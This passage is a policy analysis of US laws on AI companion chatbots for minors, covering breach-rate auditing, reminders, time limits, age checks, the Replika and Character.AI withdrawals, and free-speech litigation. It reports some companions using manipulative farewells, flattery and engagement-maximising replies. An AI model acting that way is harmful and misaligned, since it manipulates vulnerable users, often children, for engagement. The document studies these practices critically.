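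For laws about minors, the simulated users should also resemble teenagers. Language models could play teenage personas far more cheaply than the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did, but the models may not write like 13-year-olds. Even for INTIMA's short prompts, Kaffee and colleagues had to trim some of one model's messages and discard four others. Teenagers could review the simulated messages for realism without having to talk to a manipulative chatbot.

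To test a feature well, an auditor could run each simulated teenager through the same month of conversations twice, with the feature on and then off. For memory, the auditor could have the teenager mention an allergy, make a suicidal remark and share an ordinary secret in the first week, then check whether the chatbot used the first two to protect the teenager and the third to keep them talking. The results would show how well the operator had separated the helpful uses of memory from the harmful ones.

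Detecting rare failures requires many more replies than INTIMA collects. If a chatbot breaks a rule in 0.1% of ordinary replies, a sample of 368 has a 69% chance of containing no breach. An auditor would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding one, and roughly 96,000 to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value. Samples that large are feasible with automated tests, but not if a person has to read every reply.

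### Two thousand breaches a day

Imagine that 100,000 teenagers each receive 20 replies a day from a chatbot, and that 0.1% of the replies break a rule:

100,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 2,000 breaches a day

If the breaches occur at random, about 2% of the teenagers receive at least one on a given day. The share who have received at least one after *n* replies is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

Suppose 100,000 teenagers each receive 20 replies a day from an AI companion, and one reply in 1,000 is prohibited. After 30 days, 45% of them would have received at least one prohibited reply. After a year, fewer than 100 would have avoided them all. Even a low failure rate would therefore reach almost everyone, although most teenagers would receive only about seven prohibited replies in that time.

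Real breaches would probably cluster, because a chatbot is more likely to profess affection to someone who confides in it than to someone who asks for help with algebra. The same 2,000 could be ten a day for each of 200 lonely teenagers. If harm builds up through repetition, that would be much worse, even though the overall failure rate would be the same. Operators should measure how breaches are distributed as well as how many there are.

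An operator could use another model to screen replies before sending them. Suppose the screen catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies.

| Replies in one day | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Acceptable | 1,998,000 | 19,980 |

Only about 8% of the flagged replies would break the rule. The operator could still replace every flagged reply, which would reduce breaches to 200 a day but also change 1% of acceptable replies. This would probably be worthwhile for pleas not to leave. It might not be for praise or comfort, because a screen that can't distinguish encouragement from flattery would make most of its mistakes with the children who most need encouragement.

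Under California's reasonable-measures duty, the screen would count in the operator's favour even though 200 breaches a day remained. In New York it might not help, because the law covers features that produce a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. According to Brinsa, FPF considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected reply could make an operator liable. The operator could argue that a random mistake it tried to prevent is not one of the "design features" New York prohibits. The attorney general could answer that the words "at any point" would mean little if isolated replies didn't count.

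How a court would count violations is also unsettled. The law makes it unlawful to "provide" an unsafe feature to a user, so the total penalty for the original 2,000 breaches could vary widely under the $25,000 maximum.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one day |
|---|---|---|
| The feature | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each teenager who received a prohibited reply | About 1,980 | $49.5 million |
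| Each prohibited reply | 2,000 | $50 million |
| Each teenager who had access to the feature | 100,000 | $2.5 billion |

New York's 2025 AI companion law avoids much of this uncertainty by capping penalties at $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In California, a negligent operator could owe up to $5,000 for each affected child, or about $9.9 million for the day.

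The attorney general does not have to sue over every isolated compliment, and a court can impose less than the maximum penalty. But the final law gives a company acting in good faith no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties, an objection the Business Council raised to the earlier draft. A company that can't predict its liability may remove more than the law requires, including helpful replies.

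Lawmakers could use both kinds of rule. Strict liability makes sense for replies that have almost no value to a child, such as instructions to keep the conversations secret. A reasonable-measures duty is better for praise, comfort and comments on a student's mood, because even careful people disagree about which sentences are acceptable. A regulator could also publish a standard set of simulated conversations for these replies and a maximum failure rate, so that operators could check before release whether their chatbots pass.

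## Whether reminders, time limits and age checks work

An operator can comply fully with a law without helping its users if the measures it requires don't work. Most of the new laws rely on some combination of notices that the chatbot is an AI, time limits and age checks. Few researchers have tested these measures on people who use chatbots for company, so much of the evidence comes from social media and video games. That evidence is least applicable where a user's attachment to a particular character matters.

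### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

A notice can correct users who believe an AI companion is a real person, but most users don't believe this. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude from earlier research that users typically know a companion isn't a real person and become emotionally involved anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same among the users it studied.

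The closest thing to a direct test is the second experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, with 334 German students. Before a 15-minute exchange of personal questions and answers, the researchers told some students that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Afterwards, the students told it was an AI rated their closeness to the partner at 3.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.17 for the others. Their answers were also about 8% shorter. But they still grew closer during the exchange, by about 1.0 point, compared with 1.2 for those told it was a person.

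The label had a modest effect, and even that probably overstates what a reminder would do. The experiment compared people who knew they were dealing with an AI with people who believed they weren't. A Replika user learns nothing new from a notice every three hours. The experiment also excluded anyone with mental health problems, the users lawmakers worry about most.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell their classmates. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to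 weaken.

There is little experimental evidence for that step. Kleinert and colleagues found that the AI label made no significant difference to how much students wrote about themselves, their emotions or their social lives. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it wasn't. That study had only 22 participants, and neither experiment involved the kind of secret a teenager might hide from everyone at school. Still, both results count against the idea that reminders make people confide more.

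Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's other argument, that reminders can distress isolated people, is more convincing. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", explaining that there seemed to be no one else. A reminder would repeat the fact that saddens this person without offering a way to change it. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its own reality. She warns that telling users they can't reach a companion in this reality could encourage that thought. This is a single case, and nothing in the summary suggests that a reminder played a part.

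Nobody appears to have tested repeated reminders on people who already have a companion. An operator could easily do so by showing some users a notice at the start of each conversation and others the same notice at regular intervals, then comparing the two groups' distress and closeness to the companion. Until someone does, the case for a clear notice at the start is much stronger than the case for repeating it, because some children may not know they are talking to an AI and one notice is only a minor interruption for everyone else.

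Where the law requires repeated reminders, operators could time them to avoid sensitive moments. California's current rule requires a reminder at least every three hours, so an operator could show it early, during small talk, to avoid interrupting a child who has just disclosed abuse. The wording could also help. The transparent chatbot that Kim and colleagues tested acknowledged the student's feelings while mentioning that it had none. Adolescents felt less close to it, possibly because of its cooler manner.

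### Break prompts

Break prompts have the simpler aim of getting people to stop for a while. OpenAI introduced "gentle reminders" in long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but its announcement gave no results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea came from the company's joint study with MIT. The safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press for it, some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the company did not act on it for months.

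9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI says it measures success by return visits rather than session length. A break prompt therefore barely affects OpenAI's success by this measure, as long as the user comes back. It also does little for someone who can't get through a day without ChatGPT.

The best figures on prompts come from TikTok, which in March 2023 announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. Teenagers who reached the limit could continue by entering a passcode, which TikTok called an "active decision", while children under 13 needed a parent to enter one (Fortune, 2023). According to Kentucky's complaint against the company, the prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in TikTok's own experiment (ABC News, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*).

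That is a reduction of 1.4%. If prompts worked equally well on a companion app, a teenager who talked for two hours a day would stop less than two minutes sooner. A few teenagers could have cut down much more than the average, but TikTok doesn't seem to have checked. Internal documents described in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) show that it judged the tool by whether media coverage improved public trust. Kentucky alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

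Other kinds of friction have worked better. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which goal reminders, lockouts and delays reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, though they often annoyed people. In Chai's chatbot tests, adding one second before each reply also shortened conversations by 3%.

Slowing a conversation can feel hostile. Chen and Gero considered adding a long delay before each reply but dropped the idea because it seemed punitive in a short exchange. They were designing for people who use a chatbot to write, and the same delay could be much worse for a boy who has just typed that his father hit him.

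Removing a feature that keeps people in the app may work better than adding a prompt to leave. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective manipulative farewell kept people about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one. Removing one such message could save a user nearly as much time as TikTok's prompts saved in a day. The comparison is rough, because it involves adults and a different product, but it suggests that operators might start by removing these messages. If the character responds to a break reminder with "You're leaving already?", the reminder is also unlikely to achieve much.

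### What China's gaming limits show about compulsory caps

A cap that the user can't dismiss should be stronger than a prompt. China has tried this with video games on a large scale. From November 2019, companies had to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 the government reduced this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

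Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed seven billion hours of play on 2.4 billion player profiles. The data came from Unity, whose software many game developers use. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week.

| | 11 weeks before the limit | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 limit: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% |
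| 2019 limit: average weekly play | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours |
| 2021 limit: profiles playing heavily in a given week | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 limit: average weekly play | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play rose after both changes. The researchers don't think the 2019 limit backfired, because heavy play rose by as much or more in several other countries over the same weeks. They think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

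Their data is weaker evidence for that than its size suggests, because it doesn't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data, minors could have stopped playing altogether and total play would have fallen by about 6%, while the average in fact rose by 7% after the 2019 limit. A modest increase among adults could therefore have hidden a large fall among children. (Tencent's figure dates from after the first limit, so the share may have been higher before it.)

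A much smaller study did follow young people and found the opposite. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 rural adolescents three times in the year after the 2021 limit. Those who scored above the cut-off for smartphone addiction at the start reported playing 3.5 hours a week then and 2.6 a year later, and their average addiction score dropped below the cut-off.

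Yang and colleagues credit the policy, but they had no comparison group. They also selected the addiction group for its high scores, and people who score unusually high on one questionnaire tend to score lower on the next, even if nothing changes in between. The adolescents also knew the rules, which gave them a reason to report playing less. The results are consistent with a real but small reduction in playing time of less than an hour a week. The study also cites evidence that minors turned to short videos once they couldn't play, so their total screen time may have barely changed.

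Both studies suggest that a cap's effect depends on how many companies obey it. Unity's data comes mostly from small developers, and Zendle and colleagues think players may have moved to them from large companies that enforced the rules. The same could happen with chatbots, because a 15-year-old limited to two hours a day on ChatGPT can easily install another companion app. Ambrose points out that children can also get more time by opening several accounts or using a parent's. California's caps will probably reduce time on the largest products, but it is much less certain that they will reduce total time on chatbots.

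### How age checks work

Limits for minors work only if the operator knows who is a minor. There are five main ways to find out.

| Method | How it works | How it fails | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a date of birth | Anyone can lie | Very low |
| Document check | Software reads an identity document and may match the photo to a selfie | Children borrow documents; some adults have none | High, because it can link a legal identity to intimate conversations |
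| Face estimation | A model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age from a selfie | Unreliable within a few years of 18 | Moderate; it needs a face but not a name |
| Device signal | A parent marks the device as a child's, and apps check for the mark | Parents don't set it, or the child uses another device | Low |
| Behavioural prediction | A model infers age from how someone uses the account | New accounts offer little to go on; adults can resemble teenagers | Moderate to high, because it requires monitoring |

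An operator can combine several ways of checking age. Ambrose describes how ChatGPT predicts age from signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day when its user is active. An adult whom it wrongly treats as under 18 can correct this with a selfie. Most people then never have to show their face or a document, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour. Ambrose gives no error rate for the system.

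The device signal, which Ambrose prefers, suits children who have their own phones. It would be less useful for the heavy users in the study by Yang and colleagues, because 45% of them had no smartphone of their own and presumably played on someone else's.

### Errors near the age of 18

Published accuracy figures for facial age estimation can be misleading. Ambrose cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a large provider. In figures of this kind, Yoti counts an estimate as correct if it falls below a threshold in the twenties rather than 18, so a 16-year-old whom the software judges to be 19 would count as a success.

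The average error is more informative. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best algorithm's estimates from visa photographs were off by 3.1 years on average. Software has probably improved since. If the average error is now two years, and estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, the chance of a wrong result depends heavily on where the operator sets the cut-off.

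| True age | Wrong result | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Accepted as an adult | 12% | 1% |
| 17 | Accepted as an adult | 34% | 5% |
| 19 | Treated as a minor | 34% | 79% |
| 25 | Treated as a minor | 0.3% | 5% |

(These are calculations from the assumed error, not test results.)

With a cut-off at 18, the facial age-estimation software lets in a third of 17-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 21 stops most of them but also turns away four in five 19-year-olds, who would then need to prove their age with a document. No cut-off avoids both problems, because people just under 18 look much like people just over it. Performance also varies with image quality, gender and region of birth, so some groups of adults would have to prove their age more often than others.

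Behavioural prediction has the same trade-off on a larger scale. If a chatbot had 900,000 adult users and 100,000 minors, a model that identified 90% of the minors but wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. A third of the people it restricted would be adults, and it would still miss 10,000 minors.

### Why misclassified adults matter

Age checks can disrupt a companion user more than someone buying a knife online, because a mistake can suddenly change the relationship. New York will treat users as minors by default, so a 40-year-old who fails or refuses the check will have a companion that can't profess affection or ask about the job interview she mentioned yesterday.

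In California, a linked parent can relax a child's default settings, but an adult whom the operator wrongly treats as a child has no parent to do this. She could be limited to two hours a day until the operator accepts that she is an adult. Laws of this kind therefore need a quick appeal, preferably before the settings change.

Appeals about age create a risk because people have to hand over more sensitive evidence to win one. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that held them to review such appeals. A similar leak from a companion app could be much more damaging if it also revealed what people had confided. New York's rule that operators must delete the evidence promptly reduces this risk.

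### How minors get around the checks

Determined children get around strict age checks in China, where gaming rules require players to register under their real names. Yang and colleagues report that minors use a parent's identity card, trick relatives into scanning their faces, or borrow and buy adults' accounts. Grandparents sometimes hand over the phone. None of these methods requires technical skill, and more accurate face scanning wouldn't stop children whose relatives are willing to help.

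Children can also get around a law that applies only in New York by using a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another place. Or they can move to a company that ignores the law. Zendle and colleagues note that some pornographic websites haven't complied with a German law requiring them to verify age, and that many games companies haven't complied with a Belgian ban on loot boxes, which players buy for random virtual prizes.

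Age checks are still useful when some children evade them, because others won't bother to try and younger ones may not know how. But the teenagers most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to get around a check, so one that stops 80% of minors might stop a much smaller share of those who depend on the companion. Operators and regulators should measure evasion among heavy users separately.

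### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

Age checks and bans take away companions or features that some users are already attached to. In early February 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Around the same time, Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play, in Italy and elsewhere, and characters that had been affectionate for months began rejecting their users' advances.

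Many users described this as losing a partner. In research separate from their work on farewells, De Freitas and colleagues found that users who thought the update had changed their companion's identity, which the researchers call "identity discontinuity", were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less than the old one. They also found that users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

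People who post about grief or answer a survey about their companion are probably more attached than most users. The findings still help explain why changing one feature hurt people who could have kept using everything else. *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* reports that Replika users call the sadness that follows an ordinary model update the "Post-update Blues". In those cases the company hadn't removed anything, but the character no longer seemed like the same person.

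Users who value a companion most may also find it hardest to lose. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Participants were recruited from social media groups for companion users, so the result may not apply to casual users.

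Many of the people hurt by the Replika change were adults. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) cites the view, apparently about this episode, that a sanction meant to protect children harmed vulnerable chatbot users instead. By 25 March 2023, Replika had restored erotic role-play for some users, according to Reuters. The company could have spared these adults seven weeks of distress by changing the app only for users who failed an age check, but it didn't have the kind of check this required.

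### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI withdrew access more gradually. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It later offered them interactive stories instead, in which they choose what happens but can't talk freely to a character.

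No published study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access, so we don't know how many felt better, found other company or suffered a crisis. Some wrote online about saying goodbye to characters or looking for another app, but we can't tell from their posts how many moved to less restricted services. Others may have stayed by claiming to be adults. Testers for Sciences Po and BEUC got past the age limit that winter, after the change had taken effect.

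If many teenagers moved to other apps, the ban could have left some of them worse off. Character.AI was at least under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, while a small app based abroad might have no crisis safeguards. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, companions on PolyBuzz and Talkie responded manipulatively to goodbyes about twice as often as those on Character.AI. A ban on one product is therefore a poor test of what would happen if every companion excluded minors.

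Researchers could still learn a lot from the age cutoff. Users a month short of 18 that November lost open-ended chat, while those a month past 18 kept it, and the two groups should otherwise be very similar. A survey comparing their loneliness, sleep and use of other apps would come close to a randomised trial. However, it would need many participants, false ages would make differences between the groups harder to detect, and the results would reveal little about 13-year-olds.

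### What a careful withdrawal would involve

Operators in New York have less than four weeks to withdraw relational features from minors and from adults whose age they haven't checked. If they wait until the last day, many users could find on January 1 that their companion can no longer draw on past conversations.

Companies should first let adults verify their age, for example with a selfie, so that none of them loses a companion after being mistaken for a minor. Everyone else needs notice and a plain explanation of what will change. The message should come from the company rather than the character. A teenager who reads "A new law means we have to change how characters talk to you" has less reason to think she did something wrong than one whose character suddenly says it isn't her friend.

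The operator could then remove features in stages, and should start with notifications and pleas not to leave, because a character can lose both and still seem like itself. Changes to memory and manner are more likely to produce the grief that followed Replika's update. If a law requires so many of these changes that little of the character remains, a clear ending may be kinder than keeping the same name and face on a character users no longer recognize. Users could keep a copy of their conversations, and the character could say goodbye without asking them to stay.

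Some users will need more than a message. Operators know who talks to a character for hours every night and who has mentioned suicide. They could offer those users crisis contacts and, where the law allows, reduce their access more slowly. They should also record outcomes, including how many users ask for help, how many return with a new date of birth and how many complain that they are adults wrongly treated as minors. Regulators could require operators to publish those numbers. Doing so would have resolved many of the questions that Character.AI's withdrawal left open.

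## Whether these limits are lawful

A court can block a limit that works. In the United States the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging free speech. If a chatbot's reply is protected speech, New York's ban on flattering children may be unconstitutional. But a state can regulate the reply much as it regulates toys if the reply is just part of how a product works.

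American courts have not settled whether these limits are lawful, so the new laws' prospects depend largely on rulings about social media. Those rulings depend on how demanding a test the court applies. A law that restricts speech because of its topic or message must survive strict scrutiny, and few do. The state has to prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive, when a law restricts speech regardless of its message. This test requires a substantial relation to an important government interest, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025).

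### How far the Garcia ruling went

The best-known ruling on chatbots and speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025), from the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. The judge was deciding only whether to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume Megan Garcia's allegations were true.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* explains that the company cited courts that had dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

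The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But it still had to show that the replies were speech, and she found that it hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing how the two were alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to a language model.

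She was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the replies were speech. She did not rule that they were unprotected, and the company could have raised the argument again later in the case.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported an early appeal because people use AI to communicate and to find information. FIRE's concern is reasonable, because if chatbot replies had no free-speech protection at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. The case settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling on whether chatbot replies are protected.

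The judge went further on product liability, holding that Character.AI is a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern "ideas or expressions within the app". She contrasted complaints about design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, with complaints about sexual conversations and remarks on suicide.

That line is hard to apply to relational features. A character that types "Uhm" is imitating a person, which the judge treated as design. "I missed you" also imitates a person, but it conveys a message. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, including the one hearing the Raines' claims against OpenAI.

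### When a rule about design restricts speech

New York's S9051B calls what it prohibits "design features", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). That label probably won't decide whether the limits are lawful, because courts look at what a law restricts. S9051B allows "That sounds like a hard day" and prohibits "I hate that" only because of their content.

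The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar rule in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), its first ruling on California's SB 976. That law targets addictive social media feeds, and one provision banned platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. A platform could show the post but not the number, so the court treated the ban as a restriction on content. The ban failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's profession of affection is surely content too, provided that chatbot replies count as speech.

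The same ruling let California make minors' accounts private by default. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny because that setting limits who can see a post, whatever the post says. It accepted that the setting "logically serves" children's mental health by reducing screen time. California's default against persistent memory is similar because it applies whatever the child talked about. New York's memory rule is more open to challenge because it covers only health and personal matters, so it depends on the subject discussed.

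The ruling also suggests how a court might decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. Nelson explained that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it carries out human editorial directions, and probably isn't if it only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want.

Chatbots fall at different points on this scale. OpenAI has written guidelines for how ChatGPT should talk to teenagers, which helps it argue that the replies carry its own message. Chai's 2023 system chose whichever reply was most likely to keep the user talking, so Chai has a weaker claim. The First Amendment might therefore give the least protection to systems designed to keep users talking, which are the ones that worry lawmakers most. But a court would have to examine how each company trained and instructed its system to decide how much protection applies. A character's instructions may also come from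 a user, who has free speech rights too.

### The NetChoice cases

NetChoice, the technology trade association, has challenged many state laws on children's use of social media. The results are mixed.

| Earlier rule | Ruling | Similar rule for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts from minors (California) | Blocked, September 2025 | New York's bans on flattery and professed feelings |
| Make minors' accounts private (California) | Allowed, September 2025 | California's default against memory |
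| Limit notifications to minors (California) | Blocked, 2024; the state did not appeal | California's default against notifications |
| Assess and reduce children's exposure to harmful material (California) | Blocked, 2024 | California's risk assessments |
| Limit dark patterns and uses of children's data (California) | Blocked as too vague, March 2026 | New York's rules on engagement and memory |
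| Limit under-16s to an hour a day unless a parent agrees (Virginia) | Blocked, February 2026 | California's time limits |
| Avoid features known to cause harm (Arkansas) | Blocked, December 2025 | California's duty to reduce risks |
| Get a parent's permission for younger teenagers (Ohio) | Allowed, June 2026 | Parental consent in the CHATBOT Act |

Most of these are preliminary rulings, in which a judge who thinks the challenger will probably win blocks a law while the suit continues. The rulings in the third and fourth rows are bad signs for SB 1119, even though it regulates process more than New York's law does. California could answer that the earlier assessments made websites judge other people's posts, whereas SB 1119 makes an operator examine its own product. That difference matters less if the product's replies are the operator's speech.

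The Virginia case described in Bissell's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* is also awkward for California, whose time limits work in much the same way. Arkansas's law resembles SB 1119 in another respect. It let parents sue if a platform's content contributed to a suicide attempt or a child became addicted to its feeds, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that the judge thought the law prohibited too much protected speech. California's list of specific conduct is narrower than a ban on whatever a company knows to be harmful, and may fare better in court.

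In 2026, the Ninth Circuit again considered California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which supplied the fourth and fifth rows. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2026) lifted most of the injunction because NetChoice had challenged the whole law without showing everything it applied to. Challengers who want to strike down an entire law must show that its unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. S9051B also prohibits child sexual abuse material and help with suicide, so it would be hard to strike down as a whole. A company would do better to challenge the rules on flattery and opinions separately.

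The state's victory may have had little practical effect. Holland & Knight (2026) noted in March that the design code might remain unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Bloomberg Government's *Online Age-Check State Laws Run Into Constitutional Headwinds* explains that the law required websites with adult content to verify that users were at least 18. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to sexual material that is obscene for them and the check burdened adults only incidentally.

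Critics expected the reasoning in *Paxton* to spread. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, Masnick and Gellis treat the Sixth Circuit's ruling for Ohio as a sign that it has. But six months after *Paxton*, a federal judge blocked a Texas law on age checks in app stores, and Texas appealed the same day, according to the National Law Review.

*Paxton* clearly supports state laws that keep sexual role-play from minors. It offers less support for limits on flattery, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't obscene for them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because research had found only a correlation between the games and harm. New York would face the same difficulty if a court applied strict scrutiny, since no experiment has shown that relational features harm minors.

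New York's age checks do burden adults less than Texas's. An adult who refuses New York's check loses some of the chatbot's features, while one who refuses Texas's loses access to the entire pornography site. A challenge can also come too early. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit declined to rule on California's other age-check rule, in SB 976, because the checks would not start until 2027 and the state had not yet written the regulations.

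### The industry's objections and the states' replies

Tech:NYC says S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, Brinsa reports. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids. The Ninth Circuit blocked the design code's rules on data and dark patterns as vague because they depended on judgements such as whether a practice was materially detrimental to a child's well-being.

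New York's undefined terms "flattery" and "sycophancy" are at similar risk, and the Business Council called the draft's rule on optimising engagement "vague and circular". Other parts of the draft are definite, including the twelve-hour limit on using personal information. A strong label doesn't by itself make a law invalid. NetChoice argued that SB 976's term "addictive feed" was pejorative and standardless, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument. That statute defined the term by how the feed selects posts. New York could define sycophancy similarly, for example as agreeing with a claim that the chatbot would reject if someone else had made it.

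EPIC, a privacy group that supported California, argues that legislatures can remove vague wording without changing a law's substance, and that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already leave out the problematic terms. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) interprets the two California rulings as largely a defeat for NetChoice. She advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the state, but the rulings do show that a carefully written law can survive. The rulings would bind a court hearing a challenge to SB 1119, but New York is in a different circuit, whose judges can disagree.

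The Business Council also objected that a chatbot could disclose that it was AI in every conversation and still break the law. A company could turn this into a constitutional argument, because a notice restricts less speech than a ban. New York's best reply is that a notice would not achieve the same purpose, because there is evidence that people grow attached to chatbots they know are artificial.

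New York could also argue that "I missed you" is a false statement about a product, and that companies have no right to mislead customers. This argument is strong when a chatbot tells a nine-year-old it is alive, but weak when a teenager asks for a scene with Cleopatra and knows she is talking to a chatbot. The rule against claiming emotions applies in both cases, so it would be easier to defend if it were limited to claims that would deceive a child.

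### No suit yet against S9051B

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued over S9051B, but NetChoice has been suing New York over other laws. On 13 November it challenged the state's social media warning labels, which concern addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, describes the labels as forcing websites to speak for the state. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

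If NetChoice wins, operators might use the ruling to challenge mandatory reminders that a chatbot is AI. Those reminders should be easier to defend than warnings about social media's disputed effects on mental health. Courts are more tolerant of disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, and nobody disputes that ChatGPT is a machine.

Another suit could affect S9051B more directly. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice is suing to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds and requires age checks. The draft of S9051B that the Business Council opposed took its permitted age-check methods from the same article of state law. A ruling against those methods could leave New York's operators unsure how to verify that a user is an adult.

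### Whether federal law could override the states

Congress can override state laws, a step known as pre-emption. The broadest attempt came in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. While the moratorium was pending, Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that it might or might not reduce the risk to AI companies from suits like Garcia's, depending on its final wording.

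President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override those laws, but told them not to propose overriding lawful state protections for children.

That exception gives New York and California only limited help, because it restricts what officials recommend but doesn't bind Congress, and the order doesn't apply it to the task force. Opponents could also argue that S9051B isn't only a child-safety law, because it changes chatbots for adults who haven't proved their age. The order has not stopped states from legislating. When Hochul signed S9051B in October, Levy reported that Trump had warned states against regulating AI and that governors accepted that Washington could do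 more than they could.

A federal child-safety law could also displace state rules, depending on how Congress worded it. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would leave limits on memory to parents, while New York's twelve-hour rule gives them no say. An operator could obey both by always applying New York's limit, but a court might still decide that New York's rule interfered with Congress's intent to leave the choice to parents. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating whether its law set a minimum that states could exceed or replaced their rules.

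Companies can also argue that existing federal law overrides state laws. The best-known argument relies on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. It applies poorly to chatbots because the operator's own system writes the reply. In the design code case, the trial court found that NetChoice was unlikely to win on Section 230 or on the federal children's privacy law, though partly because neither side had argued the points fully.

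### Europe's overlapping laws

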